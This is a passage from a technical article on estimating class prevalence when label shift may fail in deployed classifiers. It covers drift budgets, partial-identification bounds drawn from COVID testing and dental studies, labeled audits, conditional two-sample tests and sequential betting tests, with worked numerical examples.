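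To get a single answer, most methods assume *irreducibility*, which means that the unknown component contains no share of the known one. The true weight of the known component is then its maximal proportion, so the prevalence in deployment A would be 0.171. In the running example, this would require that no positives score low. But 10 percent of source positives do, compared with 70 percent of source negatives, so one seventh of the positives' distribution could pass for negatives. If label shift holds, the maximal proportion is

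0.80 + 0.20 × (1/7) = 0.829,

and a method that assumes irreducibility reports 0.171 when the true prevalence is 0.20. If half the positives have come to look like negatives, it still reports 0.171, although the true prevalence is 0.40.

Zhu and colleagues give three applications where irreducibility is likely to fail. In gamma spectroscopy, the known component may be the energy spectrum of caesium-137, but background radiation covers all the same energies. In marketing, the known component is the customers who buy a product, and no set of customer characteristics makes a purchase certain. The third application involves people who report a health condition, and irreducibility fails there if at least some minimum share of people with the condition do not report it, whatever their other characteristics.

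Their remedy uses outside knowledge about part of the data. Suppose clinicians can say that at most 98 percent of low-scoring deployment cases are negative. Negatives then make up at most 0.98 × 0.829 = 0.812 of all cases, which raises the lowest possible prevalence from 0.171 to 0.188. If the clinicians knew the exact figure under label shift, 96.6 percent, the method would recover 0.20. Zhu and colleagues prove that a true upper limit never makes the bias worse, even if it is too loose. Their algorithm applies the limit by randomly discarding some low-scoring cases and running an existing estimator on the remaining data.

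The analyst's choice of which class to trust can decide the answer:

| Stable class | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Negatives | 0.171 to 1 | 0.343 to 1 |
| Positives | 0 to 0.30 | 0 to 0.30 |

For deployment B, the two ranges do not overlap. The histogram cannot show which range is right, because a class whose distribution is completely unconstrained can account for any mismatch with the data, so the set of possible class proportions is never empty.

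### Bounds from infection tests and dental examinations

Epidemiologists faced a version of this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when nobody knew the accuracy of the tests precisely and only a small, unrepresentative group had taken one. Stoye (2021), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, assumed that the tests had perfect specificity and a sensitivity between 0.70 and 0.95, and that infected people were at least as likely to get tested as others. The following are some of the resulting ranges for April 24, 2020, next to those from an earlier approach by Manski and Molinari, which limited the *negative predictive value*, the share of negative results that are correct:

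| Place | Sensitivity 0.70 to 0.95 | Negative predictive value 0.60 to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.3% to 29.9% | 0.4% to 52.5% |
| New York | 1.5% to 51.9% | 1.7% to 61.8% |
| Italy | 0.3% to 16.9% | 0.6% to 47.1% |

The columns differ mostly because the analysts chose to bound different quantities. A negative predictive value of at most 0.90 means that at least 10 percent of people with negative results are infected. Even if every test came back negative, the analyst would have to conclude that between 10 and 40 percent of the people tested were infected. Stoye also calculates that with 10 percent positive results, those limits imply a sensitivity between 0.22 and 0.53, far below what the medical literature supported. Limits on sensitivity do not restrict prevalence in this way. For the same reason, a drift budget should limit the distribution of scores within each class. The share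 of positives among unflagged cases changes with prevalence even when label shift holds, so limiting that share means partly assuming the prevalence one is trying to bound.

Most of the width in Stoye's ranges comes from the people who were not tested. The figures for Italy imply that about 12 to 17 percent of those tested were infected, allowing for uncertainty in the test's sensitivity. The lower end of 0.3 percent for the whole population is the case where every infected person had been tested. Assuming that infected people had at least five times the odds of getting tested would lower the upper end from 16.9 to 5.1 percent, but Stoye regards that as a strong assumption.

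Analysts can also learn about accuracy from how often two raters agree. Küchenhoff, Augustin and Kunz (2011), in *Partially identified prevalence estimation under misclassification using the Kappa coefficient*, assume that the raters have the same sensitivity and specificity and make errors independently of each other, given the true status. Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures their agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. If a share p* of cases receives a positive diagnosis, the true prevalence lies between

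p* / [p* + (1 − p*) / κ] and p* / [p* + κ (1 − p*)].

A Belgian study of tooth decay illustrates the method. At age 6, examiners found decay in 11.8 percent of 3,378 children, with a standard error of only 0.6 points. Kappa was 0.58, so by the formula the true prevalence could be anywhere from 7 to 19 percent. At age 10, the observed rate was 38.0 percent and kappa was 0.75, which gives a range of 31 to 45 percent. The increase with age is clear even though the ranges are wide. However, at age 10 the two raters' rates of positive diagnoses differed significantly, which casts doubt on the assumption that they were equally accurate.

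### When the source labels are imperfect

A budget centered on the measured sensitivity and specificity assumes those measurements were right. They often come from comparing a classifier or test with a reference that makes errors of its own. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives the narrowest possible bounds on a test's true accuracy when the reference's accuracy is known exactly or within limits.

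The correction can be large. In the study behind the US emergency authorization of the BinaxNOW COVID-19 antigen test, the test missed 15.4 percent of people who had tested positive by laboratory PCR. A widely quoted interim figure was 8.3 percent. Obradović assumes that PCR has perfect specificity but only 90 percent sensitivity, and that when PCR misses an infection, the antigen test is more likely than not to miss it too. The second assumption is plausible if PCR missed the infection because the swab picked up no virus, since both tests use swabs from the same place. Under these assumptions, the same data give an estimate that the antigen test missed between 20 and 23.9 percent of infections, which is above both published figures.

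Obradović also shows that some combinations of sensitivity and specificity are impossible even when each value is within its own range. In one example, the reference has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, and the two tests agree on 90 percent of people, half of them positive. The new test's sensitivity and specificity can each range from 0.80 to 1, but they must be equal. Suppose this test flags 24 percent of a new population in which its accuracy is unchanged. An analyst who treats the two ranges as independent gets a prevalence of 0.05 to 0.30, because those limits combine the highest value of one with the lowest value of the other. The possible pairs give a narrower range of 0.07 to 0.24. If both tests also tend to make the same mistakes, among both healthy and sick people, the upper limit on both sensitivity and specificity falls to 0.90 and the prevalence range becomes 0.07 to 0.175.

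### Using a second outcome to measure part of the drift

In some deployments, the analyst never observes the label but observes something that probably drifts with it. Lee, Jeon and Yang (2026), in *Bridge-Anchored Partial Identification of a Target Mean under Outcome-Model Drift*, consider two groups of children in a federal early childhood program. Researchers recorded the earlier group's mathematics scores in kindergarten but followed the later group only to the end of preschool. Both groups took preschool tests in mathematics, literacy and executive function, which the paper calls *bridge outcomes*.

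Their assumption concerns the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, whereas label shift concerns the inputs given the class. But the treatment of drift carries over. They split it into a part that also shows up in the bridge outcomes, which the data determine, and a remainder that no observed quantity restricts. The analyst sets a limit κ̄ on the size of that remainder. If the outcome and a single bridge are normally distributed, the identified set for the later group's average score has width

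2 κ̄ σ (1 − ρ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the kindergarten score given the inputs and ρ is its correlation with the bridge given the inputs. For example, if κ̄ is 0.3 and σ is 10 points, the width is 3.8 points at a correlation of 0.6 and 2.2 points at 0.8. A larger sample does not reduce it.

For a hospital, a bridge might be a routine blood test that new patients still take and whose results tend to change when the disease does. The method relies on the assumption that the test results and the disease drift together. With several bridges, the analyst can check whether they imply the same drift, but agreement among them does not show that the unobserved outcome moved in the same way. Lee and colleagues advise choosing the main bridge in advance, based on its meaning, because an analyst who picks one after seeing the results can move the estimate in any desired direction. If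 the bridges disagree, they recommend increasing κ̄, guided by the size of the disagreement, rather than searching for bridges that agree.

### Choosing and defending a budget

Unlabeled data can show that a budget is too small but never that it is large enough, so the analyst has to justify the budget with other evidence. The best evidence is a series of labeled samples from different years or sites. For each class and bin, the analyst can compare the frequencies across samples and take the largest difference as a starting point. Small samples limit how tight the budget can be. If each sample has 500 positives and sensitivity is constant at 0.80, the measured sensitivities for two years will often differ by several percentage points, and about one pair in 20 will differ by more than 5. A hospital with samples of that size cannot easily defend a budget much below 0.05.

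Published studies are another source. Stoye took a sensitivity range of 0.70 to 0.95 from the analysis behind Cornell University's plans to reopen in fall 2020, and the medical literature at the time supported it. Obradović mentions laboratory measurements and what doctors learn from autopsies, biopsies and responses to treatment. Laboratory accuracy alone can be misleading, because a PCR test that almost never misses virus in a sample will still miss an infection if the swab picked up no virus.

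The budget should be in units that an expert can judge. Few clinicians have an opinion on a kernel distance between feature vectors, but many could say whether the classifier might now miss 30 percent of patients instead of 20. Lee and colleagues likewise say that an analyst should report their κ̄ together with the judgment it represents. The analyst should also set different limits for different classes when the evidence differs. If there is strong evidence that f is still 0.10 and sensitivity has ranged from 0.75 to 0.85, the prevalence in deployment A is between 0.187 and 0.215, which is a much narrower range than with a budget of 0.05 for both classes.

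Even a long record can mislead an analyst. In the earlier example of screening by loss of smell, an analyst who allowed the sensitivity measured under delta to move by 10 percentage points in either direction would have put prevalence under omicron between 2.7 and 3.9 percent, when it was 10 percent. A budget is a weaker assumption than label shift, but it still fails when the drift is larger than expected. The analyst should therefore show the results for several budgets, including one that seems too large.

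### Adding sampling error

The ranges so far were calculated as if the observed frequencies were exact. With 500 cases from deployment A, the flag rate has a standard error of 0.019. If the source frequencies are known, each end of the range from 0.129 to 0.271 therefore has a standard error of 0.027. A common solution is an interval that Imbens and Manski proposed in 2004, which covers the true prevalence with a stated probability wherever it lies in the identified set. When the set is wide compared with the standard errors, the true value can be close to only one end, so a 95 percent interval extends each end by 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96, giving 0.084 to 0.316. For a narrow set, the multiplier must be closer to 1.96.

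| Deployment cases | Held-out cases per class | 95 percent interval at a budget of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Source frequencies exact | 0.084 to 0.316 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.076 to 0.323 |
| 50,000 | Source frequencies exact | 0.124 to 0.276 |
| Unlimited | Source frequencies exact | 0.129 to 0.271 |

Increasing the number of deployment cases a hundredfold reduces the width from 23 to 15 points, but no amount of data reduces it below 14. In Stoye's application, the samples were so large that sampling error would have changed the bounds no more than rounding did.

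Küchenhoff and colleagues get a similar interval by fixing the ratio of sensitivity to specificity, which makes the prevalence identifiable, and computing an ordinary confidence interval. They repeat this for every ratio consistent with the data and take the union of the intervals. The same method works for a drift budget if the analyst steps through the allowed values of s and f.

With many bins, a linear program that treats noisy frequencies as exact may find no solution even though the true set is not empty. A safe approach lets each deployment frequency vary within its own confidence interval, with intervals wide enough that all of them contain the true frequencies at once 95 percent of the time. The constraints remain linear. For 500 cases from deployment A and three bins, this gives an interval of 0.063 to 0.337, somewhat wider than the Imbens-Manski interval. If the source frequencies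 are also estimates, they need the same treatment, because the budget covers real drift and not errors in measuring the starting point.

### The objection that wide bounds are useless

A manager who asks for the prevalence may not consider "between 13 and 27 percent" an answer. Some statisticians would prefer to put a probability distribution on the unknown sensitivity and false-positive rate, an option Stoye mentions. This usually narrows the interval, but the extra precision comes from the chosen distribution, and more unlabeled data will not correct that distribution if it is wrong. A single estimate of 20 percent relies on an even stronger assumption, that the drift is exactly zero.

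Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. In the spring of 2020, some people speculated that COVID-19 was about as deadly as influenza, which would have required a very large number of undetected infections. Stoye's upper limit on prevalence implied that at least 0.26 percent of infected people in Italy had died by April 24, and this minimum had been above 0.1 percent, roughly the rate for influenza, since March 29. The range for prevalence, though very wide, was therefore enough to reject the claim. The limits on negative predictive value gave a minimum fatality rate of only 0.10 percent, which did not clearly exclude it.

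The analyst can also report the smallest budget that would overturn a conclusion. Suppose a hospital will open another clinic if prevalence is above 10 percent. For deployment A, the conclusion that prevalence is above 10 percent holds for any budget below 0.07. The conclusion that prevalence has fallen from its source value of 0.50 holds until the budget reaches 0.32, at which point sensitivity could be as low as 0.48. Managers can then discuss whether drift of that size is plausible, which is easier than agreeing on one correct budget.

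Some bounds are too wide to be useful. A hospital could not have used New York's range of 1.5 to 51.9 percent to decide how many beds to prepare. The calculation still shows which unknown makes the bounds so wide. In New York it was mainly the infection rate among untested people, so a more accurate test would have narrowed the range only a little. In deployment A it is mainly the false-positive rate, so if the hospital can label a few cases, it should include enough negatives to measure that rate.

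## Checking label shift with a small labeled sample

Labels for a few dozen deployment cases can reveal changes that no number of unlabeled cases would. A *labeled audit* is a small sample of deployment cases whose true labels the team obtains to check label shift. The team can compare the share of positives in the audit with the prevalence it estimated from unlabeled data. It can also compare the scores of audited and source cases within each class.

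### Comparing prevalence, then comparing classes

If label shift holds in deployment A, the prevalence is 0.20, so 100 randomly chosen cases should include about 20 positives, with a standard error of 4. In the hidden case described earlier, where half the positives now look like negatives, the true prevalence is 0.40 and the sample will include about 40 positives, five standard errors more than expected. If the estimate of 0.20 comes from 500 other deployment cases and 500 held-out source cases per class, its own sampling error reduces the gap to about 3.9 standard errors, which is still decisive.

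Agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than disagreement. Let s and f be the sensitivity and false-positive rate in deployment, and s₀ and f₀ their source values. Substituting the flag rate qs + (1 − q)f into the Rogan-Gladen formula gives

estimate − true prevalence = [q(s − s₀) + (1 − q)(f − f₀)] / (s₀ − f₀).

Comparing prevalences therefore measures only the net effect of the changes in the two classes. In the hidden case, that effect is 0.40 × (−0.35) / 0.70 = −0.20. In the earlier example where the two changes cancel (prevalence 0.20, sensitivity 0.45, false-positive rate 0.1875), the audit would find about 20 positives in 100, the number expected under label shift.

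Checking each class separately reveals this. Of the 20 positives, the classifier would flag about 9 instead of the expected 16. If sensitivity were still 0.80, it would flag 9 or fewer in only about 1 in 1,800 such samples.

The class-by-class comparison also shows which class changed. In 100 random cases from the hidden version of deployment A, about 16 of the 40 positives would score low, 6 middle and 18 high, while the source frequencies predict 4, 4 and 32. The 60 negatives would score about 42 low, 12 middle and 6 high, as the source frequencies predict. A team that knew only the total number of positives could not tell which class had changed.

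### How many labels a subtler change requires

Suppose sensitivity has fallen from s₀ to s₁ and the team tests for a fall at the one-sided 5 percent level. To detect it 80 percent of the time, the team needs about

n = [(1.645 √(s₀(1 − s₀)) + 0.84 √(s₁(1 − s₁))) / (s₀ − s₁)]²

labeled positives. A random sample also contains negatives, so the number of labels is n divided by the prevalence:

| Sensitivity falls from 0.80 to | Positives needed | Random labels, prevalence 0.20 | Random labels, prevalence 0.02 |
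|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 29 | 145 | 1,450 |
| 0.70 | 109 | 545 | 5,450 |
| 0.75 | 419 | 2,095 | 20,950 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. To detect the fall in sensitivity to 0.70, comparing prevalences would take about 1,120 random labels, twice as many as testing sensitivity, even with unlimited unlabeled data, because the prevalence estimate would fall only from 0.20 to 0.171.

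These figures are somewhat optimistic. A random sample of 545 cases contains 109 positives on average, but the team would have to label about 625 to have a 95 percent chance of getting at least that many. The formula also treats the source sensitivity as exact. If that sensitivity was estimated from 500 held-out positives, the audit needs 136 positives instead of 109. If it was estimated from 100, the audit needs about 10,000, because the error in the source estimate alone is almost enough to hide a 10-point change. A team with so few source positives should label more source cases before enlarging the audit.

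### Which cases to label

Simple random sampling gives every deployment case the same chance of selection. The audit sample then represents the deployment population without weighting, so this design is the easiest to analyze. But most of the labeled cases are ones the classifier already handles well.

A *stratified* audit divides the cases into groups, such as flagged and unflagged, and samples each group separately. In deployment A, 24 percent of cases are flagged, so the prevalence is

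0.24 × (share positive among flagged) + 0.76 × (share positive among unflagged).

This formula is correct whether or not label shift holds. The following standard errors are for 100 labels from deployment A, if label shift does hold and the flag rate is known:

| Design | Flagged and unflagged labels | Standard error, prevalence | Standard error, sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 24 and 76 | 0.040 | 0.089 |
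| Stratified, in proportion to group size | 24 and 76 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| Stratified, best for prevalence | 40 and 60 | 0.028 | 0.089 |
| Stratified, best for sensitivity | 14 and 86 | 0.035 | 0.079 |

The split of 40 and 60 labels follows Neyman allocation, which assigns labels in proportion to each group's size times its standard deviation. However, the team has to guess the standard deviations, and here the guess relies on label shift, the assumption being tested. In the hidden case, this allocation gives a standard error of 0.047 for prevalence, while proportional allocation gives 0.045.

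*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) makes a similar recommendation for measuring a model's performance. It advises always stratifying, with groups formed by clustering cases on their predicted performance. It recommends proportional allocation by default and Neyman allocation only if those predictions are well calibrated. *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019) instead proposes learning the standard deviations while labeling, but a team that uses too many labels to learn them ends up with nearly uniform sampling.

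The analyst has to reweight the results unless the allocation is proportional. Suppose label shift holds and a team labels 50 flagged and 50 unflagged cases from deployment A. The team will find about 33 positives among the flagged cases and 3 among the unflagged ones. Without reweighting, it would estimate a sensitivity of 93 percent instead of 80 percent. In the hidden case, the same mistake gives 72 percent instead of 45 percent.

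Many teams label only flagged cases, because someone reviews those anyway. Such an audit measures how often a flag is right, but it cannot reveal missed positives. As noted earlier, its results would look reassuring in the hidden case. They can also be exactly as expected under label shift. For example, this happens with a prevalence of 0.40, a sensitivity of 0.40 and a false-positive rate of 0.133, where the classifier flags 24 percent of cases and two thirds of the flags are right.

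Labels for unflagged cases are more informative about missed positives, since 29 percent of them are positive in the hidden case and only 5 percent under label shift. A team could label 20 unflagged cases and reject label shift if four or more are positive. This rule has a false alarm rate of about 2 percent and detects the hidden case 87 percent of the time. For a fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70 at a prevalence of 0.20, labeling about 290 unflagged cases is as informative as labeling 545 random ones, if the other figures are exact.

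An audit of unflagged cases alone can also mislead, because it doesn't measure how many flags are correct. If prevalence were 0.10, sensitivity 0.60 and the false-positive rate 0.20, the classifier would again flag 24 percent of cases and 5 percent of the unflagged ones would be positive, but only a quarter of the flags would be correct. The team should therefore label some cases from both groups, with more from the unflagged group if missed positives are the main concern.

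### Delayed labels

Dolin and colleagues point out that labels after deployment are often delayed, costly or unavailable. Delay biases the sample if labels for one class arrive sooner than those for another. Suppose a team audits 100 cases with a prevalence of 20 percent, and after a month it knows the outcome for 80 percent of the positives and 40 percent of the negatives. It then has 16 positives and 32 negatives, an apparent prevalence of 33 percent. The audit could therefore seem to contradict label shift even if label shift holds.

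To avoid this, the team can select the cases by date and wait for all of their outcomes. If it has to report earlier, it should give the range that the unresolved cases allow, here 16 to 68 positives. It should also compare the audit with unlabeled data from the same period, since the population may have changed during the wait.

Some outcomes take years to observe. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether lung cancer patients died within 24 months. They could use 123 of the 211 patients in the deployment population and excluded the others because features were missing or because follow-up had ended before 24 months without a recorded death. Excluding patients for the second reason tends to raise the apparent death rate, because it removes only patients not known to have died. Li and colleagues describe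 their analysis as limited to complete cases and don't present it as clinical validation.

### Faulty labels

Small labeling errors can look like a large violation of label shift. Suppose label shift holds in deployment A, but the audit's labelers mark 10 percent of positives as negative and 5 percent of negatives as positive, regardless of the classifier's score. They mislabel only 6 percent of all cases, but the classifier flags 67 percent of the cases they mark positive instead of 80 percent, because almost a fifth of those cases are actually negative.

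Using the same labelers for the source data does not solve the problem. At the source prevalence of 0.50, false positives would make up a smaller share of the cases they call positive, so the apparent sensitivity would be 76 percent. It would then fall to 67 percent in deployment, even though neither the labelers nor the distribution of cases within each true class had changed. With enough labels, a class-by-class test would reject label shift.

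The team should have a second person label a subset, resolve disagreements, and correct for the remaining error rate before interpreting a small gap. The labelers should also not see the classifier's output. If they tend to agree with it when a case is unclear, they will label missed positives as negatives and make the classifier look more sensitive than it is. (The next section considers AI systems as judges.)

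### One test per class

When the labels are discrete, testing label shift directly is simple in principle. For each class, the analyst runs an ordinary two-sample test comparing the audited cases with the source cases, which can use flags, score bins or features. The test does not require fitting a prevalence, so it avoids the difficulties with critical values described earlier.

As with weekly tests, the analyst can limit false alarms by dividing the 5 percent level by the number of tests, here one per class. Detecting the fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70 then takes 137 positives with two classes, up from 109 without the correction, and about 200 labeled examples of the affected class with ten classes. This increase is moderate, and finding enough examples of each rare class usually adds more to the labeling work.

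Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, combine the classes into a single test as part of a method called DetectShift. Their measure of change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. It splits the total change into two parts:

KL of inputs and labels = KL of class proportions + KL within classes,

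where the last term averages over the classes, weighted by their deployment proportions. Label shift means that this term is zero. For the two versions of deployment A, the exact values on the three bins are

| Version of deployment A | Total | Class proportions | Within classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift holds | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |
| Half the positives look like negatives | 0.163 | 0.020 | 0.143 |

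The total change is smaller in the version that violates label shift, so its size alone would mislead the analyst.

To estimate these quantities for images or text, DetectShift trains a classifier to predict whether a labeled case comes from the source or from deployment. The classifier's odds, adjusted for sample size, estimate the ratio of the two distributions. The average logarithm of this ratio over separate deployment cases estimates the divergence. Subtracting the divergence of the class proportions leaves the divergence within classes.

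The analyst then shuffles the source and deployment tags many times, but only among cases with the same label, recalculating the statistic each time. Unlike the ordinary permutation test described earlier, this shuffling keeps each sample's class proportions fixed. If label shift holds, every arrangement of the tags within a class is equally likely. Polo and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate is then at most the stated level no matter how poor the trained classifier is, although a poor classifier makes the test less likely to detect a real change.

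This proof requires the audited cases of each class to be a random sample of that class. An audit stratified by predicted label meets this requirement only if its allocation is proportional. Otherwise, it contains too many or too few flagged cases within each class. In that case, an analyst can instead compare reweighted sensitivities and false-positive rates and estimate their standard errors with a bootstrap that resamples each group separately.

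In simulations with 500 cases in each training and test set, DetectShift had considerably more power to detect changes within classes than the alternatives that Polo and colleagues tried. They also created label shift by changing the class proportions in two image collections and a set of product reviews, and the test correctly found no change within classes. When they gradually replaced handwritten digits from one collection with digits from another, the test detected the change within classes and found no clear change in the proportions.

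Their credit data are closer to a real deployment. The label was whether a Brazilian consumer would fall 30 days behind on a debt within the next three months. The distribution of financial features within each class began moving away from its August 2019 baseline immediately, well before the pandemic. Polo and colleagues think this is because interest rates, inflation and holiday spending affect how everyone uses credit. A lender that assumed label shift would have been wrong within months, and each month's labels would have taken another three months to arrive.

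All these experiments used far more labels than a typical audit. For small audits, Polo and colleagues suggest first training a classifier on unlabeled inputs to distinguish source data from deployment data, then using its output as the only feature in the labeled test. This does not affect the false alarm rate. But the new classifier cannot pick out positives that look exactly like negatives, so a team worried about them should keep the original classifier's score as a feature too.

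### Newer conditional two-sample tests

*Conditional two-sample testing* compares two populations after accounting for a third variable. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, ask whether the outcome has the same distribution in both populations at every value of the inputs. To test label shift, the analyst instead asks whether the inputs have the same distribution in both populations at every value of the label.

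"The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure" proves that if the variable held fixed is continuous, then without further assumptions, no test that keeps its false alarm rate within a set limit can detect any alternative more often than that limit. The result does not apply to ordinary class labels, which are discrete, but it does apply to numerical labels such as tumor size or blood pressure, because hardly any two cases share a label. Sorting the numbers into ranges makes a test possible, but only an approximate one, since the distribution of labels within a range may also have changed.

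One of two general methods from Lee, Cha and Kim converts any test of conditional independence into a conditional two-sample test. Conditional independence tests usually assume that the number of cases from each population is random, but an analyst normally fixes it in advance. The conversion therefore draws a random number of cases from each sample and discards the rest. The discarded share shrinks toward zero as samples grow, but it is large in a small audit. With 100 audited cases, their formula keeps only about 74 percent of the data if the analyst allows each sample a 5 percent chance of being too small for the draw. Shuffling within classes is better when labels are discrete because it discards no labeled cases.

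Their other method reweights one population so that the variable held fixed has the same distribution in both, then compares the joint distributions. For label shift, the weights are the class weights, which come from counting labels in the audit. This resembles the earlier test of reweighted source data, but it compares inputs together with their labels, so it can detect positives that look like negatives, which the earlier test missed.

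*Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic, 2026) connects several kernel distances for the same problem, which differ in how strongly they smooth over the variable held fixed. For discrete classes, with a label kernel that equals 1 for cases of the same class and 0 otherwise, they differ in how they weight the squared distance within each class: equally, in proportion to the class's frequency, or in proportion to the square of its frequency. A class that makes up 1 percent of cases gets a weight of 1, 0.01 or 0.0001. An analyst who cares about rare classes should therefore use the equally weighted version or test each class separately.

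### Testing after every label

Labels often arrive one at a time, and the betting method from the earlier section lets the team stop as soon as the result is clear. For each audited positive, the team multiplies its stake by 1.5 if the classifier missed the case and by 0.875 if the classifier flagged it. The bet is fair at a sensitivity of 0.80, because 0.20 × 1.5 + 0.80 × 0.875 = 1. The team rejects at the 5 percent level when the stake reaches 20. This takes roughly 110 positives on average at a sensitivity of 0.70. In the hidden case, where sensitivity is 0.45, it takes about 20 positives, or about 50 random labels. As before, changes in prevalence don't invalidate the test, but the source figures have to be exact.

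*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) describes two sequential tests that sound similar to a check of label shift but test for other things. One tests class proportions and assumes label shift. The other tests for a change in the outcome given the inputs and assumes that the distribution of inputs has not changed.

*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* asks whether a proposed correction predicts incoming labels better than no correction. The team fixes the class weights w(y) in advance. For each labeled case, it multiplies its stake by the probability that the corrected classifier gave to the true label, divided by the probability that the uncorrected classifier gave it. This factor equals

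w(y) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average class weight under the source probabilities for input x. The null hypothesis is that the source probabilities are still right for every input, which in a classification problem amounts to covariate shift.

The formula shows why the test cannot verify label shift. The logarithm of the factor is log w(y) − log Z(x), so its average depends on the class proportions and the input distribution, but not on which inputs go with which class. For deployment A with weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the average growth per label is

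0.373 − 1.386q,

where q is the true prevalence. The stake grows in the long run whenever the prevalence is below about 0.27. If label shift holds and the prevalence is 0.20, the stake should reach 20 after about 31 labels. It grows just as fast on average if the prevalence is 0.20 but sensitivity has fallen to 0.45 and the changes in the two classes cancel. In the hidden case, with a prevalence of 0.40, the stake shrinks, because the correction makes the predictions worse than leaving them alone.

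The test can still help a team decide whether to apply a correction. In simulations with a regression model, it had 96 percent power after 50 labels, compared with 99 percent for a test with a fixed sample size. Its false alarm rate over 200 labels was about 3 percent, but rose to 36 percent when the true variance was twice what the source model assumed. A team that estimates the weights from a pilot sample has to run the test on different cases.

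### Labels for every class

Some uses of a classifier require a guarantee for each class as well as a test for change. Han and colleagues, whose impossibility result for prediction sets appears in an earlier section, also work out how many deployment labels are enough. Their rule scores how atypical an input is of each class and includes the class in the prediction set if the score is at or below that class's threshold. They estimate the threshold from the audit's labeled cases of that class. If there are too few, the threshold is infinite, and the set always includes the class.

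With K classes, a target coverage of 1 − α and a permitted failure probability of δ, a finite threshold requires at least

log(δ / 2K) / log(1 − α)

labels per class. For 90 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence, this is 42 labels per class for two classes, 74 for 60 classes and 91 for 345. At a prevalence of 0.20, 42 positives take about 210 random labels.

Estimating the thresholds accurately takes more labels. Han and colleagues prove that to estimate every threshold to within ε, the number of labels per class must grow in proportion to log K / ε², so halving the error takes four times as many labels. They also prove that this rate is sufficient. Both results assume that the team fixes equal numbers of labels per class in advance and that the scores behave regularly near the thresholds.

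In a random stream of cases, the team also has to wait for rare classes to appear. Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes, with the most common class ten times as frequent as the rarest. Even when there were enough labels in total had they been spread evenly across classes, an average of 59 percent of the thresholds were infinite.

They also tested thresholds calibrated separately for each class on source data. Under label shift, these should keep their 90 percent coverage in every class. For a model that recognizes 60 human actions, coverage on new people was 88 percent overall but 77 percent in the worst class. On a dataset with a different camera setup and five classes, coverage was 49 percent overall and almost zero in the worst class. Shortfalls that large are evidence that the scores within classes changed. Thresholds from an audit were reliable but conservative. With 79 labels per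 class, the prediction sets in the action study were more than four times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same labels, and with 149 they were still more than twice as large.

### Using each label once

Teams often want to use the same labels to correct the classifier, set its thresholds and evaluate the result, but this reuse makes the evaluation too favorable. For example, if an analyst replaces the estimated prevalence with the audited one and then compares the two, they agree because they are the same number.

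Li and colleagues separated these uses in their lung cancer study, which did not assume label shift. They wanted to know whether a triage rule could release low-risk patients without human review. In each of 200 random splits, they used 31 of the 123 patients to correct the scores for the new death rate, 31 to set the thresholds, and 61 to evaluate the decisions.

For one of the two models, the correction reduced the share of patients needing human review from 100 to 42.5 percent. Average coverage across all patients fell only from 91.7 to 91.0 percent. But the rule released 39 percent of the patients who died within 24 months. Average coverage did not reflect this because only 28 of the 123 patients died.

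Setting a separate threshold for each class reduced that figure to about 2 percent, but the rule sent 96 percent of patients for review. At the chosen coverage, setting a usable threshold for deaths requires at least nine deaths among the calibration patients, but a group of 31 includes only about seven on average. Increasing the calibration group to 45 cut the chance of having too few deaths from 77 to 22 percent but left only 47 patients for evaluation. Li and colleagues conclude that the shortage of labeled deaths was the limiting factor. The 200 repetitions all split the same 123 patients, so they measure how much the results depend on the split and do not replace a test on new patients.

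### Combining labels with the unlabeled estimate

If the audit agrees with the unlabeled estimate, the team may want to combine them to get a more precise prevalence. Vaz and colleagues propose a weighted average,

combined estimate = w × (unlabeled estimate) + (1 − w) × (audited prevalence),

with

w = MSE of audited prevalence / (sum of the two MSEs),

where MSE is the mean squared error. The more precise estimate therefore gets more weight. In experiments with 10 to 50 deployment labels on five datasets, the combined estimate was about as good as the better of the two when one was much more precise. When they were similarly precise, its error was about 30 percent smaller than either one's. But Vaz and colleagues constructed these datasets so that label shift held, and their formula for the best weight assumes weak prior shift.

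The formula can go badly wrong if that assumption fails, because the estimated MSE of the unlabeled estimate includes its sampling error but not its bias. The following results are for 100 random labels, 500 other deployment cases and 500 held-out source cases per class:

| Estimate | If label shift holds | Standard error | Average in the hidden case (true value 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled data alone | 0.20 | 0.032 | 0.20 |
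| Labels alone | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.40 |
| Labels, reweighted to the observed flag rate | 0.20 | 0.032 | 0.40 |
| Combined estimate | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.26 |

In the hidden case, the combined estimate of 0.26 would have a standard error of about 0.027, so the true prevalence would be more than five standard errors away. More unlabeled and source data would make this worse by increasing the weight on the biased estimate.

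The third row uses the stratified formula given earlier, which takes the flag rate from unlabeled data but does not assume label shift. Adding that assumption reduces the standard error only from 0.032 to 0.025, a modest gain for the risk involved.

A team that still wants to combine the estimates should first test whether they conflict. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) reviews such a test for randomized trials and observational studies. The analyst squares the difference between the two estimates and divides it by the variance of the difference. If the result is below a chi-squared threshold, the analyst pools the data, and otherwise uses only the trial. *Pretest estimation in combining probability and non-probability samples* (2023) applies the same idea to surveys and notes that with a higher threshold, the analyst borrows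 more information but is more likely to make errors.

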